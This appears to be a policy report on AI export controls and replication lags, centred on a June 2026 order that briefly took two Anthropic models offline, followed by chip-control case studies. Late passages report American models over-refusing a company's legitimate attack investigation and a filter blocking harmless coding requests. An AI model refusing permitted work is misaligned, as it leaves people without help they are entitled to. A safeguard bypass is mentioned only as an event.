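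Distillation may help less with dangerous skills. If US models refuse to write attacks, a developer can't collect many examples from them. The Decoder suggests this as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weak results on ExploitBench.

Better training after the initial, most expensive stage can also close the gap. Z.ai, as quoted by noze, says that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all its gains came from this later training. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 about two months after GLM-5.2. Later training still takes computing power, but a developer can improve an existing model without the chips needed to train a new one from scratch.

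Developers can also choose not to catch up in a particular area. In October 2026, Moonshot said it had reduced the hacking ability of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, 2026). A low cyber score for that model would therefore be poor evidence that Moonshot couldn't build a more dangerous one. It also isn't clear how well the reduction would survive if someone downloaded the weights and trained the model further.

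### How far the frontier moves

A short lag can mean a large difference in ability because the leading models keep improving. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/3.6) over a delay of t months, or about 2.2 over four months.

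Models of a fixed ability also become cheaper to run. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of running a model to reach a given benchmark score falls by a factor of about 13 each year. This excludes the cost of training. The table assumes that both trends continue at a steady rate.

| Delay | Growth in the task length leading models can handle | Fall in the cost of a fixed ability |
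|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.2 times | 2.4 times |
| 6.5 months | 3.5 times | 4.0 times |
| 9 months | 5.7 times | 6.8 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 13 times |

METR found that the best public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours. On this trend, the model of a developer four months behind could handle tasks of up to about 12.5 hours. A control that kept rivals four months behind would preserve this advantage for as long as it worked, but it would delay their reaching any particular ability by no more than four months.

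Epoch's general index shows similar movement. The best closed model scored 159 in late April 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. That 15-point rise is almost twice the average 8-point gap between open and closed models that Epoch found in May. The comparison is approximate because Epoch recalculates old scores as new results come in. For example, OpenAI's o3 rose from 144 in the October 2025 data to 147 in the May 2026 data.

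Open models are often much cheaper than the closed models they match. AISI compared costs on cyber tasks that both models in a pair could always solve. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, so people who run the open models on their own hardware could pay more or less.

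Lower costs let an attacker try more targets. In October 2026, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each. The model started from security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users. If the cost of such attacks fell as fast as the cost of reaching a given benchmark score, each would cost about $77 a year later.

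## The June 2026 license order on two Anthropic models

Even a replication lag of a few months leaves a government time to act if its control can take effect within hours. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to its new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off worldwide less than five hours later. Commerce withdrew the order after 18 days.

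### Timeline

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the general public with safeguards that blocked many requests related to hacking. It offered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work. Most of the dates in the table come from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

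| Date (Eastern time) | Event | Time from the letter |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models | 3 days before |
| June 11 | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards | 1 day before |
| June 12, about 1 p.m. | Officials reportedly phone Anthropic and demand that it take both models down | About 4 hours before |
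| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the letter | 0 |
| June 12, about 10 p.m. | All users have lost access | Under 5 hours after |
| June 26 | Commerce exempts selected organizations from the license requirement for Mythos 5 | 14 days after |
| June 30 | Commerce withdraws the requirement for both models | 18 days after |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores general access to Fable 5 | 19 days after |

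Some secondary accounts give different dates. Noqta reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the letter on June 1, but Anthropic and Reuters, which saw a copy, say he sent it on June 12. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) places the exemption one week after the first letter, although the dates it gives are two weeks apart. TechSpot wrote that Anthropic had already restored Fable 5 with nationality checks by June 23, when a customer sued over the order. This must be wrong, because Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that the June 26 letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place.

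### The 90 minutes' notice

Many reports said the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives the most precise version, in which an Anthropic source says the government set the deadline in the 1 p.m. phone call. It would have expired at 2:30 p.m., almost three hours before the letter arrived. Tech Brew instead counts the 90 minutes from the letter, which would put the deadline at 6:51 p.m. Axios' version is more likely, since *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) also places the deadline before the letter.

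The evidence that officials set something like a 90-minute deadline is fairly good. Duncan, De Vynck and colleagues, in *White House orders Anthropic to take down AI model Fable*, cite two people familiar with the discussions, and NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* reports that an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed it to Politico. But much of this evidence comes from Anthropic's side, and the company's public statement that night did not mention 90 minutes.

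Officials say Anthropic had more warning than that. One told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company to pull the model. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

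Either way, the 90 minutes applied to an informal demand. The license requirement took effect when the letter arrived, and customers had no public sign of it beforehand, so the lead time was zero.

### When the government decided

The legal lag was less than a day if officials decided to act after Jassy's call, but they may have been considering action for longer. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration first threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after a foreign telecommunications company with alleged links to China got access to an earlier Mythos model. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out.

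That makes it harder to explain why the government allowed the release. Anthropic says officials approved it, and a source told Axios that the company had notified them several times without hearing an objection. Agencies may have disagreed with each other. An order before June 9 would have caused far less disruption, because the public was not yet using Fable 5.

The delay also looks longer if the concern is the hacking ability rather than these two products. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview since February 24, 108 days before the letter. In the formula for the protected window, T is counted from the day an ability first appears, so here T was about three and a half months. Anthropic itself limited access for most of that time.

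### Why the order worked so fast

Lutnick used an is-informed letter, which needs no public rule, and officials did not publish the letter. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not require it, S&P Global reported. According to Just Security, Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

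The June 2026 letter could end existing access to the models, whereas a letter about chips cannot switch off the ones a buyer already has. Anthropic had not released the models' weights, so every customer depended on a running service. Besides Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offered Fable 5 from the first day (AWS, 2026), and customers could also reach it through Google and Microsoft. These were a few large US companies, so cutting off access did not require finding thousands of separate copies.

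The order's speed also depended on Anthropic obeying it. Lutnick warned of "prompt criminal and civil penalties," according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. Anthropic had also filed to go public, which probably made an open fight less attractive. A company that kept serving customers while challenging the order in court could have delayed its effect.

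### The legal basis

Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power. The second is a regulation that lets BIS require a license if there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

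Both grounds are open to challenge. The law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter did not identify that item. The order also contradicted BIS's long-standing advice on remote access, and Congress was still considering a bill to give BIS authority over such access. The second ground concerns particular countries, but the order covered every foreign person. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground," partly because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech.

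Commerce may also have saved time by skipping a legally required step. In a June 18 letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), two Democrats and two Republicans asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process for identifying an emerging technology. Kessler's answer about sign-off covers is-informed letters in general, so it may not settle the question for the first ground.

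The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, a US legal software company and Anthropic customer, sued in federal court on June 23 to have the order vacated. Legion had developers in Canada and called the harm to its business "existential." Commerce withdrew the order a week later, so the brief time it was in force is poor evidence that it would have survived a ruling.

### Why Americans lost access too

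As written, the order restricted only foreigners. News Times (2026), reprinting a Bloomberg report, quotes the letter as requiring a license to provide the models to any destination worldwide or to any "foreign person" anywhere. The requirement covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, because export law treats releasing controlled technology to them as an export, known as a deemed export.

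Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. If a company in Ohio had 200 employees using Fable 5, three of them Canadian, Anthropic could see the company's account and perhaps its location, but not which requests came from the three Canadians. Serving all 200 would have risked a violation, so Anthropic cut off everyone.

Applying for licenses would probably have been slow. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* explains that the company had to submit applications through BIS's online system. More than half of the exporters in the CSIS survey reported average license waits of over 180 days. Anthropic instead negotiated with senior officials and got its first exemption in 14 days.

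The June 26 exemption avoided the nationality problem by naming organizations. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), it covered more than 100 US companies and agencies, as well as their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Naming organizations works for a model with a short list of customers, but not for one that Anthropic had offered to hundreds of millions of people.

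Officials may have partly intended to cut off Americans. Before the letter, they had asked Anthropic to withdraw the model, which would also have removed it for US users. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, suggests that the order applied to foreigners mainly because export control was the only legal tool immediately available.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, but he gave no evidence for it. An official told Axios that another company's claim to have bypassed the safeguards had prompted the action (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the bypass, but that it was unclear what evidence they had.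 Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company.

Kessler said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" from Jassy warning about the model, but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading it. He said that CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, does such assessments. Commerce published no assessment, and the letter came a day after Jassy's call, so it is hard to believe the call had no influence. Anthropic later said that CAISI researchers had tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

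Anthropic's main objection was that the flaws Fable 5 had found with the bypass were minor, and that less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same ones in Anthropic's tests. Katie Moussouris, a security executive whom Anthropic asked to read Amazon's report, also thought the government had overreacted. If Anthropic is right, the replication lag for the ability in the report had ended before the order, so the order could not delay that ability's spread.

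The government may have been worried about a more serious bypass. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was the same model behind a set of safeguards, so a more serious bypass could have given the public much more than the first one did. An administration official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because they had not reached the level of Mythos. But Anthropic said that nobody had yet found a bypass that unlocked a wide range of these abilities, and that perfect protection was probably impossible for any developer. It argued that holding every model to that standard would stop all new releases of leading models.

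Anthropic wanted officials to be able to block unsafe models, but under a law with a clear and open process.

### What changed before the models returned

Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to important new models for testing, faster reports of serious bypasses and computing power for joint research. Lutnick wrote in a June 30 letter that a license was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cyber Security News (2026).

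At the start, on June 12, an official told Axios that the models had to stay offline until the government's own security systems were stronger, perhaps for a few weeks. That delay would have been an adaptation buffer. But when Lutnick eased the order on June 26, he cited Anthropic's safeguards and cooperation. It isn't clear how much the government strengthened its defenses in 18 days.

The shutdown also took the models away from people doing defensive work. Glasswing partners lost access to Mythos 5 for at least two weeks, and those outside the United States waited longer. According to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*, more than 120 security and technology professionals signed an open letter against the order. Earlier reports gave lower totals, probably because people were still signing.

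Fortune (2026) described the outcome as a return to how things were before the order. That is roughly true of who could use the models, but other developers had learned what Commerce was willing to do. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary testing process in the president's June executive order. On June 26, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The order may have affected releases it did not legally cover, though OpenAI might have agreed to the request without it.

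### Allies and Congress

Foreign users lost access without warning and, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out, had no contractual remedy. British hospitals had been using Fable 5, according to Al Carns, a member of Parliament. A European Commission spokesman told Euronews that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners," The Decoder reported. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) quotes Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, as saying it is "never a good idea to have one option."

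Brookings, a Washington think tank, published an argument that the order treated allies as adversaries and undercut the government's own plan to export American AI. IAPP rejected the idea that the order was a deliberate "kill switch" aimed at Europe, since Americans lost access too. That is a fair point about motive, but it does little to reassure a foreign hospital that needs to know whether its software will work next month. When access partly returned on June 26, US organizations got it first.

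Woodward and Rogoyski think most countries cannot afford to train their own leading models. They recommend negotiating guarantees of access, running more models on domestic computers and keeping open-weight models as a hedge.

Much of the criticism in Congress was about the process. The four House members asked what evidence and criteria Commerce had used, and whether unrestricted models had the same abilities. In August, five senators (U.S. Senate, 2026) accepted that officials might have had real security concerns but called for a public framework set by law. Lutnick's June 26 letter illustrates their complaint about unpredictability, because he reserved the right to change the list of approved organizations "at any time."

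### The spread of the capability and the pull of Chinese models

The order was too short to show much about how capabilities spread. In AISI's tests, open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber capabilities, and the order lasted 18 days, or 8 to 15 percent of that lag. A rival probably would not have caught up in that time even without the order. The order may have interrupted distillation, but Fable 5 had already been publicly accessible for three days. The case also provides no evidence about recalling a model whose weights are already public.

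The senators worried about a different kind of spread, in which customers abandon American models because a private letter could end their access. Chinese open-weight models are cheap, and customers can keep the ones they download. The senators noted that the share price of a Chinese developer on the Entity List roughly doubled after the shutdown.

This is weak evidence that the order caused customers to switch. The developer was probably Z.ai, which began releasing GLM-5.2 on June 13, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts*. Z.ai must have built the model before the order, and investors might well have welcomed it without the order. The absence of American competition may have helped, but the order and the release came too close together to separate their effects.

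The order's effect is also hard to isolate in data on business customers. Fortune (2026) reported that 6.1 percent of businesses that spent money on AI used platforms offering open-source and Chinese models in July, up from 4.5 percent in January. The order was in force for only 18 days of that period, and Moonshot released the popular Kimi K3 in July. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) says companies were already moving to Chinese models to save money before Kimi K3 came out. Weekly figures for foreign customers before, during and after the shutdown would be a better test.

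The stricter safeguards could give some users a more lasting reason to switch. Anthropic says its new filter blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. According to the senators, a company that OpenAI's models broke into during a test in July had to use a Chinese model to investigate the attack because American models refused too many of its requests.

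## Delays compared with diffusion, and whether late controls still work

In eight of the ten cases in the table, the capability or the hardware behind it started to spread before the control took effect. A late control can still work if it limits chips, since it can reduce what a buyer gets in later years. Limiting downloadable weights after their release does almost nothing about the copies people already have.

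The lags start from different events, so each is comparable only with the diffusion in its own row.

| Control | Its lag | Diffusion it was meant to stop | Which came first | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on the A800 and H800 | 12 months after the first chip controls | A800 on offer within 3 weeks | Diffusion | High |
| H20 restriction | 18 months after the revised chip controls | About 1.45 million chips imported | Diffusion | High |
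| Remote-access rule | 49 months after the first chip controls | Renting already legal | Diffusion | High |
| Allied equipment controls | 9 to 11 months after the US controls | Rush orders during the gap | Diffusion | Medium |
| HBM rule | 5 months from first press report to last deadline | Reports of stockpiling within a week | Diffusion | Medium |
| Huawei chip rule of 2020 | 10 months from first press report to last shipment | Stockpiling under way in 2019 | Diffusion | Medium |
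| Megaspeed listing | 17 months after the US inspection | About 50,000 processors unaccounted for | Diffusion, if they reached China | Low |
| Penalties in five chip-related settlements | Median of 4 to 5 years from first violation | Immediate, on delivery | Diffusion | High |
| Ban on extreme ultraviolet machines | In force before the first delivery | No machines at SMIC | Control | High |
| June 2026 order on Anthropic's models | 108 days after staff first used Mythos Preview | No open-weight match after 6 months | Control | Medium |

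These cases are among the best documented, so they don't show how often controls fail in general. The confidence ratings apply only to the order of events. For example, Chinese companies certainly rented computing power before the remote-access rule, but nobody knows how much.

The two controls that came first had very different results. Epoch AI expects the limits on lithography machines to keep SMIC from going beyond a 5-nanometer-class process until at least the end of the decade. The order on Anthropic lasted 18 days, which was too short to protect much.

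### Flows and releases

Buyers need new chips every year. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If sales always grew at that rate, each year's chips would have one and a half times as much computing power as all earlier chips combined.

Suppose a government could stop a buyer's purchases today but acts late, and the control then works perfectly. The table shows how much computing power the buyer still gets, as a share of what it would have bought over three years without the control.

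| Delay | If purchases are steady | If purchases grow 2.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 17% | 4% |
| 12 months | 33% | 10% |
| 24 months | 67% | 36% |

Stockpiling changes these results less than might be expected. If the buyer in the growing market tripled its purchases during a 12-month delay, it would end the three years with 31 percent of the computing power it would have bought without the control. Real controls leak, so the buyer would get more than that. Still, the calculation shows how a year's delay can substantially weaken a control without making it pointless.

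To work, a control also has to stay in place. Del Sozzo et al. calculate that a proposed loosening of US policy could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. A change that large could weaken a control more than a delay of several months at the start.

Released weights are different because one copy can supply every later user, so a late ban can't create a shortage. The ban can still cover the developer's next model, which matters if that model is much more dangerous.

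Whether the remote-access rule came too late depends on what the government wants to prevent. The rule can't take back a model that a Chinese company has already trained on rented chips, but it can still greatly affect how many models Chinese companies train over the next five years.

### Effects on listed companies

The most direct statistical evidence that controls hurt their targets comes from the Entity List. In *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) used company accounts from 2012 to 2024 to compare changes at companies after BIS listed them with changes at similar companies that BIS had not listed at that point. For example, if a listed company's revenue fell 20 percent while revenue at similar companies stayed the same, they would attribute the fall to the listing.

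The study started with 1,227 listed Chinese companies, of which 149 had enough data, though the paper's summary statistics count 143. On average, listing reduced revenue by 58 percent, cash by 51 percent, total assets by 36 percent and employment by 33 percent. It had no statistically significant effect on profit or on the solvency ratio, a measure of financial health. The study found no sign that listed companies were close to going out of business.

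The damage also appeared to grow, with revenue down 35 percent after one year and 82 percent after five. This could be because companies used up their stockpiles, but the five-year figure comes only from companies listed before 2020, which may have been more vulnerable than those listed later.

The study also included only companies with at least three years of data after their listing. This leaves out companies that closed quickly or stopped reporting, as well as the large batches listed in 2023 and 2024, so the sample provides little evidence about recent listings of AI and chip companies. Albertson and colleagues also couldn't see whether listed companies had moved their business to new affiliates. If many did, part of the measured loss was business transferred to those affiliates.

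The method also assumes that companies do not change their behavior before they are listed, but Huawei and CXMT did. Still, the losses are large enough that these problems probably don't explain all of them, and they are good evidence that a listing can hurt a company that has had time to prepare. Revenue is a poor measure of military or AI capability, though, because a company could lose half its sales and still keep the laboratory that worried BIS.

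### The US–China computing gap

China has far less AI computing power than the United States. Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. The Chinese share leaves out computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, so it probably understates what they can use.

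The gap in production is wider. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with computing power equal to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia sells the equivalent of 23 million H100s. Huawei's total would be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. If Huawei could use only Chinese-made HBM, that figure could stay around 1 percent through 2028. But Nvidia sells to the whole world, and China has other chip designers and other sources of chips, so these percentages don't measure the gap between the United States and China.

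The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an earlier forecast, reached similar percentages. It put Huawei at about 5 percent of Nvidia's total computing power in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. It assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate, and called that assumption very aggressive for this reason. Epoch now thinks Huawei did make about 800,000. Huawei's production therefore grew faster than most analysts had expected, but Nvidia's growth kept it far behind.

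Money may explain part of the gap. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* estimates China's AI buildout at 15 to 20 percent of US investment. Chinese companies might invest more if they could buy better chips, but they also have less revenue to pay for them. *China’s tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026), from ChinaTechNews.com, cites Rhodium's estimate that revenue from the companies' AI laboratories covers less than 8 percent of this year's spending. Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium report, thinks financing will probably matter more than chip controls in the long run.

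### What Chinese developers say about shortages

Chinese AI executives named limited computing power and US export controls as major obstacles at a January summit in Beijing, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. Researchers from Alibaba, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu (Z.ai) spoke at the summit, which ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) covers. Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, gave a Chinese company less than a 20 percent chance of overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years.

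Business Today's *‘Stretched thin’* (2026) reports that the shortage led many Chinese companies to put products and customers ahead of long-term research. This kind of loss is easy to miss in tests of finished models, because they don't measure experiments that developers never ran.

Four days after BIS released the remote-access rule, Ganglani (2026), in *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*, reported that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, had said the company's next AI model would take longer to train because of the new restrictions. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) adds that Alibaba expected its cloud growth to slow over the coming year and return to its earlier pace in 2028.

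This suggests a control can matter even if it arrives four years late. But the statements are forecasts, because existing data centers have until February 2027 to get a license. Executives of public companies also have a reason to blame slow progress on Washington rather than on their own decisions.

Private comments might be franker. The best-known example is an unconfirmed transcript of a meeting between investors and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, which appeared online in July 2026. In the transcript, as summarized in Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China’s compute bottleneck* (2026), Liang says limited computing power keeps Chinese laboratories behind their US rivals. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, note that Bloomberg had not verified the transcript.

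The transcript gives another reason for the gap. In Momentum Works' translation, *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* (2026), Liang says DeepSeek is behind mainly in high-quality, human-labeled training data. He says the work takes time that more money or chips would not shorten, and he expects Chinese developers to handle the problem fairly well within a year. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* quotes another remark, that DeepSeek can "acquire some noncompliant chips." If the transcript is genuine, a company can have sources of noncompliant chips and still be short of chips.

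### The missing counterfactual

The current gap between US and Chinese models doesn't show how much of it the controls caused. For example, TIME cites an estimate that Chinese language models have been seven months behind US models on average. To calculate the effect of the controls, one would need to know the lag in a world without them:

delay caused by controls = actual lag − lag without controls

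Nobody can observe how far behind Chinese developers would have been without the controls, so any claim that the controls set China back by a particular number of months depends on an assumption about that lag. The controls caused five months of the seven-month lag if Chinese developers would have been two months behind anyway, and none of it if they would have been seven months behind. The controls could even have shortened the lag if they pushed developers to find more efficient methods that they would otherwise have missed.

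Critics of the controls can make the same mistake. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) finds that Chinese laboratories have narrowed the gap with leading Western models despite having much less computing power. But the controls may still have had a large effect, since the gap might have closed completely if Chinese developers had been able to buy all the chips they wanted.

Estimating the missing lag from computing power alone doesn't work well either. At the rates of progress used earlier to calculate R, a developer with a fifth of the leader's computing power would be about 15 months behind. Yet AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, a companion to a scenario of future AI development, combines a fivefold US advantage in computing power with a Chinese lag of only three to six months.

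It attributes this partly to how widely the chips are spread among companies. It puts Google's share of the world's advanced computing power at about 15 percent, OpenAI's at 5 to 10 percent and DeepSeek's at barely 1 percent. A Chinese project could therefore catch up if it gathered enough of the country's chips in one place. But on these figures DeepSeek has at most a fifth of OpenAI's share, so the spread of chips among companies can't explain why recent Chinese models lag so little. More efficient methods and distillation probably explain some of it.

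A better test would compare a company's plans from before and after a rule. If Tencent had a written schedule for training a model before the remote-access rule and revised it afterward, the difference would be a reasonable estimate of the rule's effect on that model. Researchers could then compare Tencent with a Chinese developer that rented few chips abroad. This would cover only one rule and a few companies, but it would be far more informative than the gap between two countries.

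### Leaks and domestic substitution

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chip controls alone will largely fail because smugglers get around them and better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips. It cites DeepSeek's models and Huawei's Mate 60 Pro, a 5G phone that appeared in 2023 despite US restrictions. But it accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, and recommends adding other controls, including checks on who uses advanced models through the cloud.

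A related objection is that controls create customers for Chinese chipmakers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power after the H20 restrictions. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a forecast by the research firm Bernstein that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market could fall from 66 percent in 2024 to about 8 percent in the coming years.

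The remote-access rule also seems to have pushed spending toward Chinese suppliers. TechNode's *Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly shift AI chip budgets to domestic suppliers* (2026) describes the three companies redirecting part of their planned 2027 spending on Nvidia chips and computing services. Tencent was considering moving up to half of its planned spending, according to Hindustan Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift AI chip spending to Chinese alternatives* (2026).

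Chinese chips can already do much of the work of training and running AI models. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a large model, LongCat 2.0, on more than 50,000 domestic chips. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, finds this technically plausible, although the model performs below the leading ones. He estimates that one Nvidia GB300 chip does the work of three to five Huawei chips when running models, and of eight to ten when training them.

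Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of Huawei's newest chips would need about 49 days for the main training run of a model like Kimi K3, while the same number of GB300s could theoretically do it in about five. That run may be only a fifth or less of the computing needed to develop a model, because developers have to test many designs first. Cunningham concludes that controls slow Chinese developers and raise their costs, but increasingly affect how they build models more than whether they can.

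The controls could still matter a great deal. A developer that needs ten times as long for each training run can try fewer ideas in a year, and chips that it uses for training can't serve customers. A company that gets 40 percent fewer chips than it wants each year also falls further and further behind its plan, even if its own production keeps growing.

Shifting spending from Nvidia to Huawei does little if Huawei can't make more chips. The Institute for Progress (IFP) argues that controls on chipmaking equipment keep Chinese companies from producing AI chips at scale, and that Beijing would create demand for domestic chips even if the United States sold its own freely. Both points seem fairly strong. China subsidized its chipmakers before the 2022 chip controls, and it blocked the H20 after Washington agreed to allow its sale.

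Huawei has adapted to a shortage of HBM. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use up its foreign HBM stockpile in 2026, up to a year later than Patel and colleagues forecast. Huawei also designed a chip that probably uses slower memory, which China can make in quantity, and Epoch expects that chip to make up half of Huawei's 2026 production. The chip has half the memory bandwidth of Huawei's previous leading chip, so Huawei made more chips by accepting worse performance on some tasks.

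Controls may still speed up Chinese innovation in the long run. Albertson and colleagues cite a study that found exposure to a 2007 US rule on exports with possible military uses in China raised companies' research spending by roughly 50 percent. Other studies they cite found more patents after Entity List additions. A government that wants a control to work for decades should expect its target to spend heavily on alternatives, though more research and patents do not necessarily produce a competitive AI chip.

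Holding back a control may not stop other countries from building substitutes. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the mere possibility of losing access to the US GPS system led Europe, Russia and China to spend tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. A chip control that Washington announces, delays and suspends could give China the same reason to build substitutes while leaving it free to buy US chips.

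### Encryption controls in the 1990s

The United States has tried to control easily copied software before. In the 1990s it classified strong encryption, which scrambles messages so outsiders can't read them, as a munition and restricted its export. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the knowledge spread through academic publications and open-source software while industry pushed for looser rules. The government had removed most of the restrictions by 2000.

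Open-weight models closely parallel encryption software. Limits on American exports could not take a working encryption program away from people abroad who already had it, and they cannot take back downloaded weights either. The main difference is that encryption runs on an ordinary computer, while the largest models need expensive chips, so hardware controls can still limit how widely people use those models.

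The parallel with encryption is weaker for closed models. The ideas behind strong encryption were already public, and a skilled programmer could write a new version at little cost, whereas matching a leading closed model costs far more. But researchers can change employers and take their knowledge with them, which Woodward and Rogoyski think could make controls on AI largely ineffective over time.

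## Lead-time designs

Advance notice of a control does the most harm when buyers can stockpile the item, because each extra day lets them buy more. It does little harm when companies have to build or learn something before they can comply. Governments have tried several ways to act quickly on goods that can be stockpiled while still leaving time for comments, corrections and talks with allies.

### One ban with three lead times

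The cloud company normally buys 1,000 of the hypothetical Marlow chips a month and triples its purchases when it hears of a ban. Under the simple formula, the ban binds after three times the lead time, counted from the announcement. Without notice, the company runs short immediately. With 30 days' notice, it buys 2,000 extra chips and runs short after 90 days. With 120 days' notice, it buys 8,000 extra and runs short after 360 days.

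Limited supply can change this in two ways. The factory may be unable to deliver more than 1.5 times the usual number of chips, or it may be unable to raise production at all but have 3,000 unsold chips in a warehouse.

| Lead time | Binding date with unlimited supply | With deliveries of at most 1.5 times the usual number | With 3,000 spare chips in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 0 days | 0 days | 0 days |
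| 30 days | 90 days | 45 days | 90 days |
| 120 days | 360 days | 180 days | 210 days |

The warehouse makes no difference with 30 days' notice, because the company wants only 2,000 extra chips. With 120 days' notice, the company runs out of chips to buy, and the binding date comes 150 days sooner. A government that knows the maker's spare capacity and unsold stock can therefore estimate how much harm a month of notice would do.

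A lead time of zero is hard to achieve because most of the notice before recent US rules came from leaks during drafting. An earlier effective date would therefore gain very little.

The table compares nine designs, and a government can combine several of them.

| Design | Who acts | What starts the clock | Diffusion it can outrun | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate effect with a narrow savings clause | Agency | Release of the text | Orders placed after the release | Lawful sellers stop until they understand the rule | News leaks during drafting |
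| Staged dates | Agency, then companies | A published calendar | Purchases of the items in the first stage | Several sets of terms at once | Buyers rush to beat the later dates, or a new government cancels them |
| Private letter, then public rule | Agency, then one seller | Delivery of the letter | That company's sales or online service | Unequal treatment | Competitors keep selling |
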